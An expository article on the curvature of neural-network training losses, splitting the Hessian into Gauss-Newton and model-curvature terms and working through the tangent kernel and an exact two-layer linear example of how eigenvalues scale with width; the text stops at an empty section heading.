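# The Hessian of a neural network's loss at initialisation: Gauss-Newton curvature, negative curvature and the effect of width

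## The curvature of a training loss and its two terms

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along different directions. This curvature limits the step size of gradient descent and determines whether a Newton step leads downhill. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices. The Gauss-Newton term contains only first derivatives of the network and, for the usual losses, never contributes negative curvature. The model-curvature term contains the network's second derivatives and can contribute curvature of either sign. In a wide network with random weights, under the scaling that most theory assumes, the Gauss-Newton term has a few eigenvalues whose size does not depend on the width. The model-curvature term has many more, which shrink roughly as one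 over the square root of the width.

### Loss, parameters and Hessian

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$, such as an image, into one or more numbers. The vector $\theta$ contains the network's $P$ adjustable parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer of neurons to the next, and the rest are biases, which shift those signals. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function, such as $\tanh(z)$ or the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and output, and the number of neurons in it is its width $n$.

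Training begins from random initialisation: a program draws every weight independently, usually from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the training loss, an average over $M$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The function $\ell$ scores a single prediction. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, give the square loss for regression and the softmax cross-entropy for classification as the most common choices. They also warn about constant factors. PyTorch's mean squared error has no factor of one half, so for a network with one output every Hessian eigenvalue is twice as large as for the loss $\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i (f(x_i;\theta)-y_i)^2$.

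The loss Hessian $H$ is the symmetric $P\times P$ matrix with entries $H_{pq}=\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_p\partial\theta_q$. To see what it measures, take a unit vector $v$ and move the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ along it:

$$L(\theta+\varepsilon v)\approx L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta)^\top v+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,v^\top H v.$$

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top Hv$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $H$, the curvature equals its eigenvalue. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so the curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A direction of negative curvature, along which the loss bends downwards, therefore exists exactly when at least one eigenvalue is negative.

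Newton's method fits a quadratic to the loss at the current point and moves to the quadratic's minimum, but there is no minimum if $H$ has a negative eigenvalue. As Martens (2014) points out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, the quadratic can then decrease without limit as the step gets longer, so the method needs a safeguard, such as damping (adding a positive multiple of the identity to $H$), to keep the step finite.

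### Two norms that can disagree

The operator norm and the Frobenius norm both measure the size of a symmetric matrix. The operator norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is the strongest curvature, of either sign, along any direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it is easy to compute without finding the eigenvalues.

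If a symmetric matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 1, its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 1. If it instead has $n$ non-zero eigenvalues, half of them $+1/\sqrt n$ and half $-1/\sqrt n$, their squares sum to $n\times 1/n=1$, so the Frobenius norm is still 1, but the spectral norm falls to $1/\sqrt n$.

| Number of eigenvalues | Size of each | Operator norm | Frobenius norm | Sum of fourth powers |
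|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000001 |

As $n$ grows, the curvature along every direction shrinks toward zero, even though the Frobenius norm stays at 1. A matrix can therefore keep a constant Frobenius norm and still have a negligible effect on a step in any one direction.

### The split for squared error

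Suppose the network has a single output, and let $r_i=f(x_i;\theta)-y_i$ be the residual on example $i$. With the loss $L=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i r_i^2$, the first derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_p}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

Both factors in the sum depend on the parameters, so differentiating again calls for the product rule. The target is a constant, which means that the derivative of $r_i$ is just the derivative of $f(x_i)$. Collecting the entries into matrices,

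$$H=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2 f(x_i)}_{S}.$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton term and $S$ is the model-curvature term. The matrix $\nabla^2 f(x_i)$ in $S$ is the model Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the network's output rather than of the loss. Some papers, including *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano, 2026), define the residual as target minus output, so the second sum has a minus sign in front of it, but $S$ is the same matrix.

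A model with one parameter is enough to illustrate how the two terms combine. Let $f=\theta^2$, with a single example whose target is 1. Then $G=4\theta^2$ and $S=2(\theta^2-1)$. At $\theta=0.5$ the two terms are $1$ and $-1.5$, so the loss has curvature $-0.5$. At $\theta=0.8$ they are $2.56$ and $-0.72$, so the curvature is positive even though $S$ is still negative. At the solution $\theta=1$, $S$ is zero and $H=G=4$. At $\theta=2$, $S$ is $+6$ and adds to the curvature.

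### The split for any loss, with K outputs

The same calculation works for $K$ outputs and any twice-differentiable $\ell$. For example $i$, let $J_i$ be the $K\times P$ Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\ell$ in the outputs, a vector of length $K$, and $A_i$ the $K\times K$ matrix of its second derivatives in the outputs. By the chain rule the loss on this example has gradient $J_i^\top g_i$. A second differentiation acts on $g_i$, which changes with the outputs at the rate $A_iJ_i$, and on $J_i$, whose derivatives are the model Hessians. Averaged over the examples, this gives

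$$H=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{ik}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_i)}_{S}.$$

For squared error $A_i$ is the identity and $g_i$ is the vector of residuals, which brings back the earlier formula.

Softmax cross-entropy needs a little more work. The softmax turns the outputs $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into class probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Write $y$ for the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. *DyKAF* (2025), a paper on an optimiser, goes through the differentiation step by step. The softmax has derivatives $\partial p_k/\partial z_j=p_k(\delta_{kj}-p_j)$, where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k=j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the derivative of the logarithm cancels the $p_k$ in front and leaves the gradient $g=p-y$. One more derivative gives

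$$A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

If a network assigns equal probability to each of ten classes, $A$ has nine eigenvalues of $0.1$ and one of zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to adding the same constant to every output, which doesn't change the probabilities.

With cross-entropy, the output gradient is still a residual (predicted minus actual probabilities), but $A$ now depends on the prediction. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) shows that if $\epsilon$ is the probability that the network assigns to wrong classes, the operator norm of $A$ is at most $2\epsilon$ and the absolute entries of $g$ sum to exactly $2\epsilon$. Provided the network's derivatives stay bounded, both $G$ and $S$ therefore approach zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1 on every example, whereas under squared error a perfect fit removes only $S$.

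### Negative curvature can only come from S

A loss is convex in the outputs when $u^\top A_i u\ge 0$ for every vector $u$. Squared error passes trivially, since $u^\top u$ is a sum of squares. For softmax cross-entropy,

$$u^\top A u=\sum_k p_k u_k^2-\Big(\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the numbers $u_k$ under the probabilities $p_k$, and a variance is never negative. Now take any direction $v$ in parameter space:

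$$v^\top G v=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (J_iv)^\top A_i\,(J_iv)\;\ge\;0.$$

So $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. If the loss has negative curvature along some direction $v$, then $v^\top Sv$ must be negative and larger in magnitude than $v^\top Gv$.

The argument also shows that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, which is itself at least minus the operator norm of $S$. This bound does not involve the Frobenius norm of $S$. When $S$ has very many tiny eigenvalues, like the model-curvature term in the table, $H$ can have many directions of negative curvature, but the negative curvature is weak in all of them.

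$S$ can be negative where $H$ is not, as the case $\theta=0.8$ showed. A negative $S$ is most likely to make $H$ negative along directions where $G$ is zero, and a large network has many of these. Each example contributes a matrix of rank at most $K$ to $G$, so $G$ has at most $MK$ non-zero eigenvalues. When the network has more than $MK$ parameters, there are directions $v$ along which no training output changes to first order ($J_iv=0$ for every $i$), and the curvature along them comes from $S$ alone.

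Not every natural loss is convex in the network's outputs. Martens gives an example in which the network predicts both the mean $\mu$ and the log-variance $\gamma$ of a Gaussian, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the target. With target 2 and both outputs at zero, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs has rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$. Its determinant is $-2$, so one eigenvalue is negative, and the argument that $G$ has no negative eigenvalues no longer applies.

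### When the model-curvature term vanishes

$S$ is a sum of products, output gradient times model Hessian, and it is zero whenever one factor is zero throughout.

The model Hessian is zero if the model is linear in its parameters, even if the model is nonlinear in its input. A weighted sum of fixed functions of $x$, with the weights as parameters, meets this condition. So does the classifier in *DyKAF*, whose outputs are $z=Wx$, with the entries of $W$ as parameters. Its full Hessian contains only input products $xx^\top$ and the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. In *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) use this to interpret the split for a general network. $G$ is exactly the Hessian the loss would have if one replaced the network by its first-order expansion in the parameters, and $S$ is the correction for the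 network's nonlinearity in them.

A network can be linear in its input and still have a nonzero $S$. A deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no activation function, is linear in $x$, but its output contains products of parameters. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) worked out its Hessian layer by layer. They found that $S$ contributes only to the blocks that pair weights from two different layers, so the blocks that pair a layer with itself come from $G$ alone.

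The Hessian of a ReLU network can differ from $G$ even where the Hessian exists, because the network multiplies parameters from different layers. For $f=a\max(0,wx)$ with $wx>0$, the output is $awx$, and its mixed derivative in $a$ and $w$ is $x$. Martens argued that the two matrices coincide wherever the Hessian exists because the ReLU's second derivative is zero except at the origin, but this overlooks the products between layers. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, correctly state that ReLU activations alone do not remove the residual part of the Hessian in the parameters. Dauphin and colleagues note that the residual part does disappear on the diagonal.

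The output gradient is zero when the network fits every training example exactly. Dauphin and colleagues give this as the reason so many studies discard $S$. The reason is sound near the end of training if the network is large enough to fit the data. If the best available fit leaves residuals, $S$ does not vanish at the minimum. The reason also fails at random initialisation, where the residuals are about as large as the targets.

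### The link to the Fisher information matrix

Both common losses are negative log-probabilities. Up to a constant, squared error is what one gets from a Gaussian with mean $f(x;\theta)$ and variance 1, and cross-entropy comes from the softmax probabilities themselves. A network with such a loss is a statistical model $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and it has a Fisher information matrix:

$$F=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\Big[\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x_i,\theta)\;\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x_i,\theta)^\top\Big].$$

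The labels $\hat y$ in this average are sampled from the model's own distribution, not taken from the training data. Dauphin and colleagues give a short argument for why $F$ equals $G$ here. $F$ is also the average Hessian of the loss under these sampled labels, so we can apply the split and average each term. The matrix $A_i$ does not depend on the label under either loss, so averaging leaves $G$ unchanged. The output gradient is the prediction minus the sampled label, and this difference averages to zero, so the average of $S$ is zero. The Fisher matrix therefore contains no information about the network's second derivatives, even though it can be defined as an expected Hessian.

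Martens proves that the equality holds more generally, whenever the loss is the negative log-probability of an exponential family whose natural parameters are the network outputs $z$. In that case $\log p(y\mid z)=z^\top T(y)-\log Z(z)$ for some function $T$ and normalising constant $Z$, so the second derivative of the loss in $z$ is that of $\log Z$ and does not depend on the label $y$.

The equality $G=F$ depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. Moving that boundary changes $G$ and $S$ but not $H$. Martens follows an earlier recommendation to count the softmax as part of the loss, and the equality holds under this convention. If the softmax is counted as part of the network instead, the loss is $-\log p_c$ as a function of the probabilities, $A_i$ has the single non-zero entry $1/p_c^2$, and $G$ becomes the average of $\nabla\log p_c\,\nabla\log p_c^\top$ over the real training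 labels. Machine-learning papers call that matrix the empirical Fisher, and it is a poor approximation to the curvature. In Martens's example, the model is $f=\theta$ with a single target of 0, and the loss $\theta^2/2$ has curvature 1 everywhere. $F$ and $G$ are both 1, whereas the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$ and vanishes at the minimum. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains that statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix $F$ above, which machine-learning authors call simply the Fisher.

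### Origins and names

The Gauss-Newton method fits curves by least squares and goes back to Gauss's 1809 work on the orbits of celestial bodies. It takes a Newton step but leaves out $S$. Schraudolph extended the method to other losses in a conference paper, *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products* (2001), and a journal article, *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent* (2002). The extended Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues for the standard regression and classification losses, and Schraudolph also showed how to multiply it by a vector without storing it.

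Most authors introduce $G$ as an approximation to $H$ that takes less computation because it needs only first derivatives of the network. *Error whitening* (2026) calls this the typical view but contrasts it with the repeated observation that Gauss-Newton steps work better than Newton steps with the exact Hessian. If so, leaving out $S$ improves the steps as well as saving computation. Martens offers some speculative reasons. One is that the contributions of single examples to $G$ can never cancel, so a subset of the data gives a steadier estimate of $G$ than of $H$.

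Papers use many names and symbols for the two terms. In *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training* (2019), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied the split in wide networks and wrote the Gauss-Newton term as $I$, which is easy to mistake for an identity matrix. *Depth, Not Data* (2026), on deep linear networks, keeps the symbols of Singh and colleagues, while *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026), on pruning, uses its own name for $S$. Riedl and colleagues refer to the Hessian's "non-convex contribution".

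| Source | Gauss-Newton term, G | Model-curvature term, S |
|---|---|---|
| Martens | generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) | no name |
| Jacot and colleagues | $I$ | $S$ |
| Singh and colleagues | outer-product Hessian, $H_o$ | functional Hessian, $H_f$ |
| Dauphin and colleagues | Gauss-Newton matrix | Nonlinear Modeling Error (NME) |
| Bolshim and Kugaevskikh | Gauss-Newton component | tensor component |
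| *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* | generalized Gauss-Newton term | curvature-residual term |

### The kernel parameterisation and the tangent kernel

Nothing so far depends on the width. To compare networks of different widths one has to fix how the weights scale with $n$, and most of the theory uses the convention of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. If $a^{(l)}$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$, which has $n_l$ neurons, the next layer receives

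$$z^{(l+1)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_l}}\,W^{(l)}a^{(l)}+\beta\, b^{(l)},$$

and applies the activation function to it. All entries of $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ start as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the influence of the biases. Each entry of $W^{(l)}a^{(l)}$ is a sum of $n_l$ terms with random signs and so has a typical size proportional to $\sqrt{n_l}$. The factor in front cancels that growth, and the signals keep the same size at every width.

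Practitioners usually leave out the factor $1/\sqrt{n_l}$ and draw the weights with variance $1/n_l$. This gives the same distribution of functions at initialisation but different derivatives. In the kernel parameterisation, the derivative with respect to a weight leaving layer $l$ is $1/\sqrt{n_l}$ times as large, and the Hessian entry for two weights leaving layers $l$ and $m$ is $1/\sqrt{n_l n_m}$ times as large. A statement about how Hessian eigenvalues depend on width is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the parameterisation. Learning rates also depend on it. Jacot and colleagues used a rate of 1.0, which they compared to a rate of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

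The central object in this setting is the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between parameter gradients of the outputs:

$$\Theta_{kk'}(x,x')=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f_{k'}(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

The tangent kernel on the training set has $MK$ rows and columns, however many parameters the network has. The entry for two outputs is large when a parameter change that moves one also moves the other. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialisation tends to a non-random limit, and that it then stays constant during training.

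A network with one hidden layer shows why the kernel has a limit. Let $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_jx)$ for a scalar input $x$. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\sigma(w_jx)/\sqrt n$, so the output weights contribute $\frac1n\sum_j\sigma(w_jx)\,\sigma(w_jx')$ to the kernel. This is an average over $n$ independent neurons, so it converges as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. Under the usual convention, the sum lacks the factor $1/n$ and grows in proportion to the width. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes this divergence.

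For squared error, the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$ equal those of the tangent kernel divided by $M$, so they also approach fixed values as the width grows. For $S$, Jacot and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that the sum of squared eigenvalues tends to a finite limit, while the sums of all higher powers tend to zero. The same is true of $n$ eigenvalues of size $1/\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows.

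## A two-layer linear network whose Hessian can be written down exactly

One of the smallest networks with both kinds of curvature has a single input $x$, a hidden layer of $n$ neurons without an activation function, and a single output:

$$f=\frac{x}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_iv_i.$$

Neuron $i$ has input weight $u_i$ and output weight $v_i$. The $2n$ weights start as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the factor $1/\sqrt n$ comes from the kernel parameterisation. The single training example has target $y$, and the loss is $L=\frac12 r^2$, where $r=f-y$ is the residual.

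Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) used this network with $x=1$ and $y=0$ as a warm-up in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) call it the uv model in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*. The numerical case below uses $y=1$ instead, because with $y=0$ an output of 0 would already fit the example and $S$ would be zero.

### The two terms

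The first derivatives of the output are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}=\frac{x\,v_i}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}=\frac{x\,u_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

With one example and one output, $G=\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, which has rank one. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is the squared length of the gradient,

$$\lambda=\frac{x^2\big(|u|^2+|v|^2\big)}{n}.$$

Both $|u|^2$ and $|v|^2$ are sums of $n$ squares that average 1, so $\lambda$ is about $2x^2$ at any width. $\lambda$ is also the tangent kernel, which is a single number here.

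The second derivatives are zero except for the two weights of the same neuron, where $\partial^2 f/\partial u_i\partial v_i=x/\sqrt n$. Multiplying by the residual and writing $a=rx/\sqrt n$ gives

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0 & aI\\ aI & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix swaps the $u$ half of a vector with the $v$ half and multiplies by $a$. A vector with two equal halves is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a$, and a vector with opposite halves has eigenvalue $-a$. There are $n$ independent vectors of each type, so $n$ of the eigenvalues of $S$ are $a$ and the other $n$ are $-a$. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) relies on the equivalent property that the square of the second-derivative matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the matrix can have only two eigenvalues, equal in size and opposite in sign.

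### Adding them together

The eigenvalues of a sum of two matrices are not in general the sums of their eigenvalues. In this example a change of variables solves the problem. Let

$$p=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\qquad q=\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}.$$

This only changes to another set of perpendicular axes in parameter space, so the eigenvalues stay the same. Since $u_iv_i=\frac12(p_i^2-q_i^2)$, the output becomes

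$$f=\frac{x}{2\sqrt n}\big(|p|^2-|q|^2\big).$$

The gradient of $f$ in the new variables is $\frac{x}{\sqrt n}(p,-q)$, and $S$ is now diagonal, with $a$ in the $p$ coordinates and $-a$ in the $q$ coordinates:

$$H=\frac{x^2}{n}\begin{pmatrix}p\\-q\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p\\-q\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}+\begin{pmatrix}aI&0\\0&-aI\end{pmatrix}.$$

A step that changes $p$ in a direction perpendicular to $p$ and leaves $q$ fixed is perpendicular to the gradient, so $G$ contributes nothing and the curvature is exactly $a$. There are $n-1$ independent directions of this kind. Similarly, there are $n-1$ independent directions that change $q$ perpendicular to itself and leave $p$ fixed, all with curvature $-a$.

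Only two dimensions remain, one along $p$ and one along $q$. Taking unit vectors along $p$ and $-q$ as axes, $H$ restricted to this plane is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{x^2|p|^2}{n}+a & \dfrac{x^2|p||q|}{n}\\[2mm] \dfrac{x^2|p||q|}{n} & \dfrac{x^2|q|^2}{n}-a\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $|p|^2=|q|^2=n$, the diagonal entries are $x^2+a$ and $x^2-a$ and the other two are $x^2$. The trace is then $2x^2$ and the determinant is $-a^2$, so the last two eigenvalues are

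$$x^2\pm\sqrt{x^4+a^2}.$$

The condition $|p|^2=|q|^2=n$ is fairly typical of a wide network with random weights. By the formula for $f$, the output is zero when $|p|=|q|$, and zero is also its average over random weights. The sum $|p|^2+|q|^2$ equals $|u|^2+|v|^2$, which is close to $2n$ in a wide network. The condition holds exactly if, for example, every $u_i$ is 1, half of the $v_i$ are 1 and the other half are $-1$.

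### The numbers for two widths

Let $x=1$, $y=1$ and $f=0$, so that $r=-1$. With $n=10{,}000$, there are 20,000 parameters and $a=-0.01$. The Hessian has 9,999 eigenvalues at $0.01$ and 9,999 at $-0.01$. The remaining two are $1\pm\sqrt{1.0001}$, or about $2.00005$ and $-0.00005$. The large eigenvalue is an outlier, and the other 19,999 form the bulk of the spectrum.

| | $n=100$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
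|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 | 20,000 |
| Positive bulk eigenvalues | 99 at 0.1 | 9,999 at 0.01 |
| Negative bulk eigenvalues | 99 at −0.1 | 9,999 at −0.01 |
| Last small eigenvalue | −0.00499 | −0.00005 |
| Outlier | 2.00499 | 2.00005 |
| Trace of $H$ | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared eigenvalues of $H$ | 6 | 6 |
| Operator norm of $S$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Frobenius norm of $S$ | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Two checks confirm the list. The diagonal of $S$ is zero, so the trace of $H$ must be $\lambda=2$. In the list, the two large groups at $\pm0.01$ cancel and the last two eigenvalues add up to 2. The squares of the eigenvalues should add up to 6, with $2^2=4$ from $G$, $20{,}000\times0.0001=2$ from $S$, and nothing from twice the trace of $GS$, since that trace is $2x^2rf/n$ and $f=0$. In the list, the squares add up to $1.9998$ for the two large groups and $4.0002$ for the last pair, which makes 6.

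### Many negative directions, all of them weak

Exactly half of the eigenvalues are negative at both widths, but they are small compared with the outlier. At the larger width there are 10,000 negative eigenvalues, and none exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, which is 1/200 of the outlier. At $n=100$ the ratio is about 1/20.

The formula for $f$ shows why the curvature in these directions is so weak. A step of length 1 perpendicular to $p$ adds 1 to $|p|^2$, which raises the output by only $1/(2\sqrt n)=0.005$ at $n=10{,}000$. The output is below its target, so the loss falls by about 0.005. A step of the same length along the gradient of $f$ raises the output by 1.41.

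The Frobenius norm of $S$ is $\sqrt2\,|rx|$ at every width, and that of $G$ is $2x^2$. At $x=1$ and $r=-1$, $S$ is therefore 71% as large as $G$ in the Frobenius norm, but at $n=10{,}000$ it is 0.5% as large in the operator norm.

### How far the outlier moves

$S$ shifts the outlier by only 0.00005 at $n=10{,}000$, although its eigenvalues are of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 at that width. The shift is this small because the gradient of $f$ has a $p$ part and a $q$ part of equal length, and $S$ has curvature $a$ on one and $-a$ on the other, so their first-order contributions cancel. This leaves a second-order shift of approximately $a^2/(2x^2)=r^2/(2n)$. When the width grows from 100 to 10,000, the bulk eigenvalues shrink by a factor of 10 and the shift of the outlier by a factor of 100.

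This does not depend on the choice $f=0$. For arbitrary weights, the trace of the two-by-two block is $\lambda$ and its determinant is $-x^2r(r+2f)/n$, so its eigenvalues are

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{4}+\frac{x^2\,r(r+2f)}{n}}.$$

The outlier is therefore about $\lambda+r(r+2f)/(2n)$ in a wide network. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) bounds the average gap between the top eigenvalues of $H$ and of the tangent kernel by order $1/\sqrt n$ for one hidden layer, and mentions in a footnote the stronger rate $1/n$, which the exact formula gives here.

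Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, followed the trace of $H$ during training instead of its top eigenvalue, which they describe as harder to analyse. The two are nearly equal at initialisation. The random draw of the weights changes the top eigenvalue much more than $S$ does. Kalra and colleagues note that $\lambda$ has mean 2 and variance $4/n$ when $x=1$. Its standard deviation at $n=10{,}000$ is therefore 0.02, which is 400 times the shift caused by $S$. Someone who computed the top eigenvalue for several draws would see this spread, and could isolate the shift only by subtracting each draw's $\lambda$.

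Random weights also change some of the other figures. When $x=1$, the output has mean 0 and variance 1, so with $y=1$ the squared residual averages 2 instead of 1. The sum of squared eigenvalues of $H$ then averages about 8 instead of 6, and a typical bulk eigenvalue is somewhat larger than 0.01. The last small eigenvalue is positive when the output lies between a third of the target and the target, which happens in about one draw in five. In those draws, $n-1$ eigenvalues are negative instead of $n$. These changes don't affect how the eigenvalues scale with width.

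### What the example leaves out

If the input is a single number, adding training examples would change little. The network multiplies every input by the same factor, $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i u_iv_i$, so all the gradients are parallel and $G$ still has rank one. A linear network with one output can have several outliers only if its inputs are vectors. $G$ then has as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are linearly independent inputs.

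Singh and colleagues worked out the spectrum of $S$ for a linear network with one hidden layer and any number of examples, inputs and outputs. Let $\Omega$ be the average over the examples of the residual vector times the transposed input vector, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The non-zero eigenvalues of $S$ are plus and minus the non-zero singular values of $\Omega$, each repeated once per hidden neuron, and the kernel parameterisation divides them by $\sqrt n$. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) derives the same eigenvalues in a different way. With a single scalar input and output and one example, $\Omega$ is $rx$, so the eigenvalues are again $\pm rx/\sqrt n$. Because $\Omega$ is an average, adding examples cannot raise the number of non-zero eigenvalues above the limit set by its dimensions, and examples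 whose products of residual and input have opposite signs partly cancel.

An activation function breaks the exact repetition. Every neuron in the linear network has the same second derivative, $x/\sqrt n$, but with a nonlinear activation it depends on the neuron's own weights. Singh and colleagues plotted the spectrum of $S$ for linear networks with 15 hidden neurons and three to five classes, and found flat steps 15 eigenvalues wide. For nonlinear networks, the curve was smoother and passed roughly through the steps. The ReLU is a simple intermediate case. With a positive scalar input, a neuron with negative $u_i$ outputs zero and contributes nothing to either term, while the others behave as in the linear network. About half of the eigenvalues are then exactly zero and only about a quarter are negative.

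The share of negative eigenvalues depends even more on the shape of the network. $S$ is zero in the block that pairs the $u$ weights with each other, so $H$ has no negative curvature along any step that changes only $u$. $H$ therefore cannot have more negative eigenvalues than there are weights in $v$, which is $n$. The example reaches this limit, which is half of the parameters only because both layers have $n$ weights. With $d$ inputs, the first layer has $dn$ weights and the limit drops to one eigenvalue in $d+1$. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, this is one in 785.

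In deeper networks, the share of negative eigenvalues can shrink towards zero as the width grows. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) studied a ReLU network with $d$ inputs, two hidden layers of $h$ neurons each and two outputs, trained with cross-entropy loss. The weights start from He initialisation, which makes each weight Gaussian with variance 2 divided by the number of signals entering its layer. Arjevani proved that the Hessian has at most $(d+5)h$ negative eigenvalues, while the network has more than $h^2$ parameters. The reason is similar to the one above: $S$ is zero in the block for the $h^2$ weights between the two hidden layers. With 10 inputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, at most 15,000 of about 1,014,000 eigenvalues are negative, or 1.5%.

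## The Gauss-Newton term: a few large eigenvalues set by the tangent kernel

The linear network of the last section has one outlier because it has one training example and one output. With $M$ examples and $K$ outputs, $G$ can have up to $MK$ non-zero eigenvalues, but usually only a few are large. The tangent kernel determines all the non-zero eigenvalues.

### One spectrum in two matrices

Stack the Jacobians $J_i$ of all the examples into one matrix $J$, with a row for each output on each example and a column for each parameter. For squared error,

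$$G=\frac1M J^\top J,\qquad \Theta=JJ^\top.$$

$G$ has $P$ rows and the kernel matrix $\Theta$ has $MK$, yet their non-zero eigenvalues agree up to the factor $1/M$. Suppose that $\Theta u=\lambda u$ with $\lambda\neq0$. Then

$$J^\top J\,(J^\top u)=J^\top(JJ^\top u)=\lambda\,J^\top u.$$

Multiplying $J^\top u$ by $J$ gives $\lambda u$, so $J^\top u$ is not zero and is an eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Swapping $J$ and $J^\top$ gives the converse. Multiplying by $J^\top$ also keeps perpendicular eigenvectors perpendicular, so each non-zero eigenvalue occurs equally often in both matrices.

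For example, suppose there are two training examples and one output, and the two gradients have length 1 and inner product 0.9. The kernel matrix has rows $(1,\,0.9)$ and $(0.9,\,1)$ and eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The non-zero eigenvalues of $G$ are half of these, 0.95 and 0.05. The eigenvector for 0.95 is along the sum of the two gradients, and a step in that direction raises both outputs together. The eigenvector for 0.05 is along their difference, and a step in that direction raises one output and lowers the other. The more similar the two gradients are, the less a step of fixed length can separate the outputs, and the weaker the curvature along the difference of the gradients.

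The rank of $G$ is at most $MK$, so $G$ is flat in at least $P-MK$ directions. A network with 196 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 10 outputs has 1,208,010 parameters including biases. With 256 training examples, at most 2,560 of the eigenvalues of $G$ (about 0.2%) are non-zero. Jacot and colleagues point out that a global minimum with zero loss is therefore part of a surface of solutions with at least $P-MK$ dimensions, and that the flat directions of $G$ are tangent to this surface.

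### The kernel in the limit of large width

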